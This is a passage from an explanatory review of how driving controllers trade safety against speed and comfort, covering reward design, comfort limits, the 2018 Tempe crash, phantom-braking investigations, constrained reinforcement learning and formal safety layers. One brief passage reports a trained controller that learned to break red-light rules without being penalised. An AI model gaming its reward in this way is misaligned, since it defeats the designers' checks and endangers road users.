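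Dividing flow by density gives a speed of about 35 km/h at capacity with or without learned controllers, so the extra capacity did not make cars faster. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the gains did not compromise safety, but they publish no collision counts or time-to-collision results for these simulations. The simulations also leave out lane changes, so no car cuts into a gap.

### One car with a fast mode and a comfortable mode

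In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) let a simulated passenger ask for a faster or a more comfortable ride. They trained a separate deep Q-network for each request, which changes the car's speed by up to 3 m/s each second. The test road had one lane in each direction, two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing.

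Both rewards subtract 50 points for a collision. They subtract 10 for speeding, for failing to stop at a red light or for a pedestrian, and for stopping without a reason. The differences lie in the other terms:

| | Fast | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on TTC, if below 2 s | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on a typical human headway | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight on speed, as a share of the limit | 3 | 1.5 |
| Jerk penalty | None | Jerk squared |
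| **Result:** average speed | 4.51 m/s | 4.40 m/s |
| **Result:** average headway | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |
| **Result:** average TTC | 5.6 s | 5.5 s |
| **Result:** average jerk | Not reported | 0.205 m/s³ |
| **Result:** collisions in 25 drives | 0 | 0 |

The comfortable mode more than doubled the average headway but lowered the average speed by only 2.5 per cent, probably because traffic lights and other cars limited the speed in both modes. This fits the earlier calculation that a longer headway hardly delays the car that keeps it. On a busy road it would delay the traffic behind, but this test did not measure that delay.

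The test cannot show which mode is safer. Each mode had no collisions in 25 drives, so its collision rate could still be as high as 11 per cent per drive (the 95 per cent upper bound). Average time to collision was almost the same across modes, and in the lightest traffic it was lower in the comfortable mode (3.7 seconds against 6.7).

The speed curves look smoother in the comfortable mode, but how much smoother is unknown without a jerk figure for the fast mode. The jerk penalty is strong. Going from a steady speed to the hardest braking within one second loses 9 points, nearly as much as running a red light.

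### When caution causes danger

A controller can also be too careful. It may brake for no good reason, hold up the traffic behind it, or wait so long for a gap that it never joins a motorway.

Needless braking is more dangerous the harder the car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 7 m to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs 22.5 m, so anyone following less than 1.5 seconds behind will hit it.

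Even a gentle stop can cause problems for other drivers. If a car blocks a lane for 30 seconds while 1,500 vehicles an hour arrive, and the queue then clears at 1,800 an hour, the stop delays about 75 vehicles by a combined 19 minutes. Each driver who joins the queue also has to notice it and brake in time.

Stopping at a merge to wait for a safer gap can make joining the traffic much harder. A car that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 12.5 seconds to reach 25 m/s. By then it is 156 m behind a car that was already travelling at that speed, so it needs a gap about six seconds longer than if it had merged at full speed. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass at random intervals, and a car merging at full speed needs a three-second gap. About 37 per cent of gaps are long enough for that car, but only 5 per cent are long enough for a car starting from rest, which needs nine seconds.

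Designers run into this conflict when they train controllers. Braoui and colleagues at first penalised their controller for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or crossing, and it stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, it learned to break the rules without being penalised. They solved this by placing an imaginary stationary car at the stop line, which the controller could approach like any other car.

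Simulations in which the surrounding cars react probably underestimate the danger of excessive caution. The surrounding cars in this test, like IDM cars, choose speeds that let them stop in time, so they would rarely hit a car that braked needlessly. Replayed cars cannot react, so they would hit such a car too often and exaggerate the danger. Crash records from robotaxis, which differ in how cautiously they drive, are more direct evidence.

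### When flow and safety improve together

Shortening the response delay helps both safety and traffic flow, because a car that reacts sooner can follow more closely at the same risk. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025) prove in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway* that a suitably tuned column with ordinary ACC is string stable if its time gap is more than twice the longest delay between a command and the car's response. At 30 m/s, cutting that delay from 1 second to 0.5 seconds would shorten the required gap from 2 seconds to 1 second and raise the flow from about 1,670 to 3,130 vehicles an hour.

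Radio links between cars can shorten the gap further. In cooperative ACC, each car transmits its acceleration to the one behind, which can respond before a change in distance is visible. The required gap becomes

$$T > \frac{2\tau_0}{1+k}$$

where $\tau_0$ is the longest delay and $k$, which must be below 1, is how strongly the car responds to the transmitted acceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and $k$ = 0.5, the limit falls from 1 second to 0.67.

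A four-car test described by Korbmacher and colleagues supports this. The cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC and stable with the cooperative version. Even with communication, the gap can be too short. In the simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), a column was stable with a headway of 0.5 seconds but not with 0.2 seconds.

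*Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites an estimate that a lane could carry about 4,000 vehicles an hour if every car had cooperative ACC, while ordinary ACC would make little difference. That flow requires an average headway of 0.9 seconds, which at 30 m/s leaves a clear gap of 22.5 m. If the radio link between cars failed and a car's own sensors took one second to respond, the car would travel 30 m before braking. The cars would need to widen their gaps as soon as the link became unreliable.

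A car may be able to detect traffic beyond the car directly ahead without a radio. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas et al., 2022) reports that using radar to track two cars ahead instead of one is enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios. This would be easier to introduce than cooperative ACC because it works even if no other car has the system.

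Flow can also improve when only a few cars leave more room. On the hilly track, Ciuffo and colleagues set one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap column to the longest gap. The column lost much less flow after a slowdown, and at the higher test speeds it recovered with a higher flow than columns whose cars all had the same setting. The result may depend on the shape of that track, but the wave-smoothing cars on Interstate 24 used the same principle.

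## Does a smoother ride make collisions harder to avoid?

A car that brakes at a steady rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 67 m to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², but only 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². After 25 m of braking, the gently braking car is still moving at 15.8 m/s (57 km/h).

A limit on jerk also lengthens the stopping distance, because the car takes longer to reach full braking. With a limit of 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.6 seconds to reach a braking rate of 8 m/s² and about 40 m to stop. With a limit of 20 m/s³, it needs 29 m to stop.

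These differences matter only when a hazard appears late. A controller that starts braking 2.1 seconds earlier can brake at 3 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² and stop in the same place. Driving gently most of the time therefore doesn't make a car less safe, unless a comfort limit also prevents it from braking hard in an emergency.

### Controllers with fixed comfort limits

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested limits of this kind. Without the limits, their controllers often went beyond the extremes of human driving, braking sharply and steering hard at the last moment to avoid collisions. This was possible because cars in the simulator could switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second.

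The researchers then had the simulator work out, at every step, which commands would keep the car within the limits:

1. The car's present acceleration and the jerk limits determine how much forward and sideways acceleration it may have at the next step.
2. The simulator tries 17 steering rates and calculates which forward accelerations are allowed with each. It has to consider the two together, because a car that slows down in a bend can steer more sharply without exceeding the sideways limit.
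3. It looks for the largest rectangle of steering rates and accelerations in which every combination is allowed.
4. It spreads the controller's seven accelerations and 13 steering rates across that rectangle. Where possible, the middle command repeats the previous action.

The simpler alternative, clipping, keeps the commands fixed and cuts back any that exceed the limits. Suppose the 13 steering rates run from −30 to 30 degrees a second in steps of five, and the car is going so fast that only −4 to 4 is allowed. Clipping leaves three different commands (−4, 0 and 4), while respacing keeps all 13, about 0.7 degrees a second apart. The disadvantage of respacing is that the same command has a different effect at different speeds, so the controller also has to observe the edges of the rectangle and its own previous action.

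The table shows the results for the 10,000 test scenes, averaged over three training runs. The percentages are shares of cars.

| Limits | Commands | Collisions (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 0.48 | 98.7 |
| Extremes of human driving | Clipped | 1.68 | 96.8 |
| Extremes of human driving | Respaced | 1.65 | 96.9 |
| Normal driving | Clipped | 2.12 | 92.5 |
| Normal driving | Respaced | 2.27 | 92.7 |

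With respaced commands, the looser limits raised the collision rate to 3.4 times its original level, and the stricter limits raised it to 4.7 times. The results hardly varied between training runs, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

Respacing made little difference to collisions. Under the looser limits, it had fewer collisions than clipping, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Under the stricter limits, clipping had slightly fewer. Respacing helped more clearly with staying on the road and reaching goals.

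### Did the limits cost little?

Under the looser limits, the share of cars that reached their goals fell by less than two percentage points, mostly because more cars crashed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue from the small size of this drop that the looser limits do little harm, but collisions and departures from the road together grew by 1.6 points. A car left the simulation when it collided, left the road or reached its goal, so the remaining cars must have run out of time, and that group grew by only 0.2 points. Under the stricter limits, more than half of the drop in cars reaching their goals came from cars that were too slow.

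The researchers acknowledge that comfort "directly constrains defensive reactivity". They reply mainly that the rate of 0.48 per cent was never a realistic baseline, because it depends on manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. This is a strong objection. The simulated tyres also never slip, so a swerve that would make a real car skid always works in simulation.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the limits themselves. Passengers would not accept violent braking in ordinary traffic, but most would prefer it to a crash. The researchers note that even the looser limits are well within what a car can do. The most useful comparison would be with a controller limited only by the car's tyres and brakes, which the study did not include. Such a controller would probably collide more often than 0.48 per cent of the time, but how much more often is unknown.

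Some of the extra collisions may come from incomplete learning. The test scenes are recordings of human traffic, in which crashes are rare, so a skilled driver could presumably have avoided most of the collisions without exceeding the extremes of human driving. All the controllers had the same amount of training, and those with limits may have needed more of it to learn to brake early.

The limits also did not produce a smooth ride. Under the looser limits, the controller accelerated or braked beyond the normal range on about 74 per cent of steps. Its simple reward included no incentive to drive more gently than the limits required.

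Unlike a limit, a comfort penalty in the reward always discourages harsh driving but still allows it when crashing would lose the car more points. This is an advantage in an emergency. With Gigaflow's cautious weights, for example, a car loses far fewer points by braking hard than by crashing. Rothenhäusler and colleagues treat this flexibility as a weakness, since a penalty can't rule out any manoeuvre. They suggest combining penalties with limits, and note that developers can choose looser limits if they want more room for emergencies. They did not test limits that loosen only when a collision is near.

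### Slippery roads

On a slippery road, the tyres may allow less than a comfort limit does. A tyre has a fixed amount of grip to share between braking and steering, so the largest possible sideways acceleration is approximately

$$a_{\text{lat}} = \sqrt{(\mu g)^2 - a_{\text{lon}}^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². If $\mu$ is 0.3, the car cannot brake harder than 2.9 m/s², so the gentle stop of 67 m is already about the shortest possible. Braking at 2.5 m/s² leaves only 1.5 m/s² for steering around an obstacle. Under these conditions, an abrupt manoeuvre can cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

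Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a controller for this situation. Their measure of safety combines the distance to the obstacle with how close the car is to losing stability. A state counts as safe only if some sequence of commands would keep the car safe for a set period, whatever disturbances occur. The researchers used recordings of a real car driven in extreme conditions to estimate which states meet this standard.

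In simulation and on a real car, the controller reached its goal more often than the comparison methods, manoeuvred more smoothly and kept larger safety margins. Smoothness and safety improved together, plausibly because sharp steering can start a skid on that surface. The result does not carry over to dry roads, where a car has far more grip to spare.

### Learning emergency manoeuvres from racing

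A controller that has only driven gently has no practice at braking or swerving hard. Racing provides a lot of this practice, because driving a track as fast as possible often means staying close to the limit of the tyres' grip.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a small network to race among 15 other simulated cars. The network's only inputs are 170 distance measurements across a 90-degree view ahead. The reward at each step is $5T^2$, where $T$ is the throttle setting between 0 and 1. The reward has no collision penalty, but a crash ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that crashed at full throttle would lose up to about 500 points of discounted future reward.

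The only other term subtracts 2 points when the steering jumps from one extreme to the other between steps. The penalty is there for realism rather than comfort, because real steering cannot move that fast and controllers that learned to steer this way in simulation weaved from side to side on real hardware.

The researchers trained one version to overtake cars travelling in the same direction and another to drive against the traffic. They then put both into a one-tenth-scale car without further training and sent a second car towards it at a model intersection. The baseline was a conventional controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem. Each controller had ten attempts per scenario, at 1 m/s:

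| Controller | Avoided car from the right | Avoided car head-on | Avoided car from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained to overtake | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trained against traffic | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the side-on scenarios, the racing controllers were ahead by only one attempt, which means little. The head-on result is stronger evidence, but if the conventional planner and the controller trained against traffic were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 per cent of the time.

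Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the planner's poor head-on result to its slower calculations, which took 13.2 milliseconds compared with 0.2 for the network. That difference seems too small to explain the result. If both cars were travelling at 1 m/s, they would have moved only 2.6 cm closer in 13.2 milliseconds. The researchers chose a simplified model of the car so that the planner could run in real time, and this may have mattered more.

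The test also provides little evidence about hard braking, because the network's throttle setting cannot go below zero and it can slow down only by letting the car coast. At 1 m/s, a car with good tyres could stop within about 6 cm, so these manoeuvres were probably far from the limit of grip. The results show that avoidance skills learned in a race can transfer to a different setting, but not how well they would work in a full-size car at road speeds.

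Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, studied how to regain control of a car that is already skidding. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels, is designed to prevent a skid rather than end one. Expert drivers regain control by drifting, using both steering and throttle while the tyres slide. The researchers had a controller learn to drift by racing in simulation, then trained it further to return to normal driving as fast as possible. They counted a car as recovered only when its steering, sideways slide and rotation were all small and steady, and it was close to its original path and pointing along it.

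Across 294 simulated skids, the racing-trained controller recovered nearly three times as often as a standard path-following controller. It also did better than a controller trained only on recovery, which is the best evidence that the racing itself helped. On a one-tenth-scale car, it outperformed the path follower from all three starting states tested. From the hardest state, it recovered half the time, while the path follower never did. In simulation, the controller received the car's exact state, and the study did not address how to detect other traffic.

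A simulator that enforced comfort limits would prevent this kind of practice. Developers could instead train one controller for everyday driving and another for emergencies, but they would need a reliable way to decide when to switch.

### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows that limits on braking can matter on a real road. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's engineers had written explicit rules for emergency braking, and its driving system was not a reinforcement learning controller.

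The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the system still could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

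| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | The system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
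| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and already slowing slightly for a planned turn. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within the system's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 31 mph, or to about 22 mph with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³. Both the delay and the system's jerk limit therefore increased the impact speed.

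Slowing down might also have given the woman time to get out of the way. The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the NTSB also cites a test-track reconstruction in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

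Late recognition was a larger problem than the braking limits. At the first detection, the car was about 107 m away, and braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 65 m. If the system had recognized what was in front of it within two seconds of that detection, the car could have avoided the collision without exceeding any ordinary comfort limit. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, also failed to brake in time. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

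The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with a policy of not braking when a crash was unavoidable, while also removing other safeguards. Uber later eliminated the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

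### Braking for no reason

Uber's concern about false alarms was not unreasonable, since a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. Suppose the system thinks there is a probability $p$ that a hazard is real. Let $H$ be the harm that immediate braking would prevent if it is, and $F$ the expected harm from braking if it isn't. Braking at once is better when

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

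If needless braking does a hundredth as much harm on average as failing to brake for a real hazard, the system should brake whenever $p$ is above about 1 per cent. The threshold would be lower with a pedestrian ahead and nobody close behind. A system can also reduce $F$ by braking moderately while it checks whether the hazard is real, because moderate braking gives the driver behind more time to react.

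Recent US cases give some idea of how often needless braking leads to crashes. They involve driver assistance and automatic emergency braking, not driverless cars:

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports involving a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | None |
| Daimler lorries, 2017–2022 | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 |

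The Tesla figures come from *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), in which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed a four-year investigation. Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

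The lorry reports are more worrying because 13 of them involved an alleged injury and one a death, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the lorry by only 5 mph. NHTSA upgraded this investigation in October 2025 and was still requesting data from Daimler in April 2026, as its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) shows.

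Hyundai is recalling 421,000 cars in the US, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The recall will update the cars' software, because their front cameras may trigger the brakes too early. Consumer Reports describes four crashes, with four injuries, and says another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind in each crash.

The share of reports that involve a crash ranges from zero for Tesla to about 7 per cent for Daimler, but these figures can't be used to rank the systems by danger. Lorry operators may report a false activation only when it has consequences, while many Tesla owners complained after the press covered the problem. The figures also leave out the crashes that automatic braking prevented, which a designer would need to know about before making a system slower to brake.

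## Can constraints or a safety layer remove the conflict?

When a controller maximizes a weighted sum of safety, speed and comfort, enough speed or comfort can always outweigh some extra risk of a collision. Designers can prevent this by limiting the risk directly, or by checking every command before the car carries it out. Both approaches prevent many crashes in tests. But designers still have to choose the limit, or decide how badly other drivers might behave, and that choice determines how much speed the car gives up.

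### A limit in place of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward. The controller receives a reward for progress and comfort, and a separate cost for danger, such as 1 for each collision. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the standard form of the problem, which for a single cost is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. A designer can set $d$ to one collision per 10,000 drives, which is easier to judge than a penalty in points.

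Most algorithms solve this with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the controller for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises if the measured cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price. If pulling out into smaller gaps earns 2 more points per drive but raises the chance of a collision by 0.1 percentage points, the controller gains from doing so only while $\lambda$ is below 2,000.

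Once $\lambda$ settles, the controller is again maximising a weighted sum, with $\lambda$ as the collision penalty. But the algorithm has searched for a weight that meets the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess one. With a strict enough limit, this would correct the low crash penalties that Knox and colleagues found in published rewards. However, this method doesn't push the controller to be safer than the limit requires. If collisions become rarer than that, $\lambda$ falls and risky driving becomes worthwhile again.

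The multiplier also reacts late, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The controller then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. Stooke and colleagues added one term that responds to the size of the current violation and another that responds to a rising cost. In simulated robot tasks, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations during training.

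### What an average leaves out

If the limit is one collision per 1,000 drives, a controller that crashes once in 1,000 drives meets it, even if it could easily have avoided the crash. Averages of less serious violations can hide even more. For example, if the limit is an average of one second per drive spent too close to the car ahead, a controller that keeps its distance on 99 drives and tailgates for 100 seconds on the next meets it exactly.

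Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, raise the same concern about lane keeping, where staying in the lane on average could still be catastrophic. Their method gives the controller its remaining safety budget $z$ as an extra input. Leaving out discounting, the budget starts at $d$ and shrinks with every cost $l$:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - l_t$$

When $z$ drops below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward. In the tailgating example, after one second of close following, the controller would have to keep its distance for the rest of the drive. With an infinite penalty, the limit would apply to every drive instead of the average across drives. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so training only approximates this.

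Another option is a multiplier that varies with the situation, penalising risk heavily at a blind junction and not at all on an empty road. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that using a neural network to set the multiplier makes the swings worse, and can penalise safe places because they are near a hazard. To counter this, it adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately.

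### A safe distance that can be proved

A safety layer checks each command as the car drives. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three designs. The layer can replace an unsafe command with a fallback such as braking, change it to the nearest safe command, or offer the controller only safe commands. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated drone, all three prevented every safety violation, and replacement earned the highest reward on average. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used the third design to enforce comfort limits.

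To check a command, the layer needs a definition of safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe gap is

$$s_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

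The formula describes a bad case in which the leader brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the follower accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last gives the leader's.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. As an illustration, take $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², with both cars doing 20 m/s. The follower needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 m to stop and the leader covers 25 m, so the safe gap is 40 m. Changing one assumption at a time, for cars 4.5 m long, gives:

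| Assumption | Safe gap (m) | Time gap (s) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 2.0 | 1,600 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22 | 1.1 | 2,720 |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 | 1.6 | 1,970 |
| Leader can stop instantly | 65 | 3.3 | 1,030 |

The conflict between traffic flow and safety has therefore moved into the choice of $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$.

When the gap becomes too short, the follower must start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying these rules never hits its leader, provided the leader doesn't brake harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverse. The failsafe on the Interstate 24 cars had no such proof, because it did not account for a leader that brakes hard.

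If the leader in the first row braked at 10 m/s², it would stop in 5 m less than assumed. A follower that braked at only 4 m/s² could then hit it at about 6 m/s. Real cars can usually brake harder than 4 m/s², which leaves some margin.

The model also has rules for cutting in, right of way and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification to prove safe distances for cars that travel in the same direction and for cars that meet head-on in one lane. With the illustrative values, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need a safe distance of 131 m. No rule can keep a car from being hit when it has nowhere to go, so the model guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash.

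### Where other cars could go

At a junction or during a lane change, a single safe distance isn't enough. A layer can instead use set-based prediction, which calculates every position another vehicle could reach. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second, it could be anywhere within a 5.5 m stretch of its lane. After two seconds the stretch is 22 m long, and after three it is nearly 50 m. The layer then checks a proposed command as follows:

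1. It calculates the area that each nearby road user could occupy at every moment of the next few seconds.
2. It calculates the area its own car would occupy if it carried out the command and then a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
3. It accepts the command if these areas never overlap and the car ends up somewhere it can safely stay.
4. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback that the layer approved one step earlier.

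The last step is essential because it ensures that the car always has an escape that the layer has already checked. The guarantee depends on other people staying within the assumed limits on acceleration and steering. Krasowski and colleagues note that developers often settle for a weaker guarantee, "legal safety", which does not cover unavoidable collisions caused by others.

### Braking gradually near the boundary

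A layer that acts only at the last moment would brake abruptly. Control barrier functions avoid this by limiting how fast a car may use up its safety margin. Let $h$ be the margin, positive when the car is safe. At every step the layer requires

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

where $\eta$ is here the largest share of the margin that the car may use in one step. Suppose $h$ is the gap minus 1.5 seconds' worth of travel, and a car doing 20 m/s approaches one that holds 15 m/s. With steps of a tenth of a second and $\eta$ = 0.05, the condition works out as:

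| Margin left (m) | What the layer permits |
|---|---|
| 10 | Holding speed or braking |
| 5 | Braking at 1.6 m/s² or harder |
| 1 | Braking at 2.9 m/s² or harder |
| 0 | Braking at 3.2 m/s² or harder |

If the controller proposes a command that isn't permitted, the safety layer finds the closest one that is. As long as a permitted command always exists, a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. But if the lead car were doing 10 m/s, the car behind would need to brake at 6.5 m/s² at zero margin, which may be impossible on a wet road. The difficulty is therefore finding a function $h$ that never requires more than the car can do. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to find one can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

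Some layers learn the condition from data. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one with a learned linear estimate of how each command affects the safety cost. Such a layer needs no hand-designed $h$, but it can allow a dangerous command if the estimate is wrong.

### States with no way out

Reachability analysis calculates the states from which a car can no longer avoid a collision, and the car must then stay out of them. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Within 25 m it can no longer stop. Suppose it also has room to swerve, can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² and needs to move over by 2 m. It can then still get past from about 18 m away, so a safety layer that considered only braking would intervene too early.

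Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this calculation for every state $x$. Let $h(x)$ now be positive if the car has crashed or lost control, and negative otherwise. The value of a state is

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min_u \max_w V(x')\Big\}$$

where $u$ is the car's command, $w$ a disturbance such as a patch of ice, and $x'$ the next state. The calculation starts with $V = h$ and repeats, looking one step further ahead each time. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, some way of driving keeps the car safe whatever the disturbances do, within their assumed bounds. An exact solution is the least restrictive check possible, since it forbids only commands that could leave the car with no escape.

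The problem is the number of states. With 100 values for each of six quantities, there are a trillion combinations, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four quantities. Jiang and colleagues' controller for slippery roads needs six, so they estimated $V$ from data instead. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs, which the researchers expanded into about 4.4 million samples by mirroring and shifting them. Such an estimate lacks the mathematical guarantee.

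They then used $V$ as the cost in constrained reinforcement learning, with the multiplier method from Stooke and colleagues. Nothing overrides the controller while it drives. In simulation, it had to steer around a stationary obstacle and reach a point 80 m along the road without leaving the road or turning too far. Each version had ten runs:

| Version | No collision | Reached the goal | Average steering angle |
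|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 5.3° |
| Cost based on present danger only | 100% | 70% | 5.9° |
| Ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% | 6.6° |

Looking ahead seems to have helped the car recover after passing the obstacle, but ten runs are too few to be sure. If the full method and the version without foresight were equally good, all three failures would still occur in the version without foresight about one time in ten. The full method's ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a collision rate of up to 26 per cent.

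The test shows no loss of speed, but it was unlikely to show one because the controller only steers and a separate system maintains the speed. In the real-car comparison, the learned controller and a conventional planner drove at similar speeds, about 15 m/s. The learned controller's peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees, compared with 11.3 for the planner, and its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24. The obstacle was stationary in this comparison too, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller would perform in traffic.

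### Ranking the aims

Designers can also rank safety above speed and comfort, so that no amount of either makes up for extra risk. The controller first keeps only the safest actions, then picks the fastest or most comfortable of them.

If safety strictly outranks speed and comfort, then speed and comfort will almost never affect the choice of action, because two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk. Suppose that in the next second, accelerating carries a collision risk of three in a billion, holding speed two in a billion, and braking one in a billion. If the risks stayed in that order, the controller would keep braking until the car stopped.

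Designers can treat all actions that pass a safety check as equally safe. The controller can still brake hard in an emergency, but hard braking earns no extra credit for safety when a gentler command also passes. The drawback is that a tiny increase in risk can move an action from being treated as fully safe to being ruled out. Designers also still have to decide where to set that threshold, instead of how to weight safety against the other goals.

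### A comparison on a simulated highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these approaches in CARLA. Each controller chooses whether to speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lanes. The plain controller is a deep Q-network rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions. The Lagrangian controller adds a constraint. The action-checked controller ranks its actions by expected return and takes the highest-ranked action that passes a safe-distance check.

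The full method also checks actions, but it uses up to 11 networks. If the check rejects the first network's choice, a network trained without that action proposes another. When the gaps ahead and behind are both too short, the rules may allow only "hold speed", a default action that has not been proven safe in that situation.

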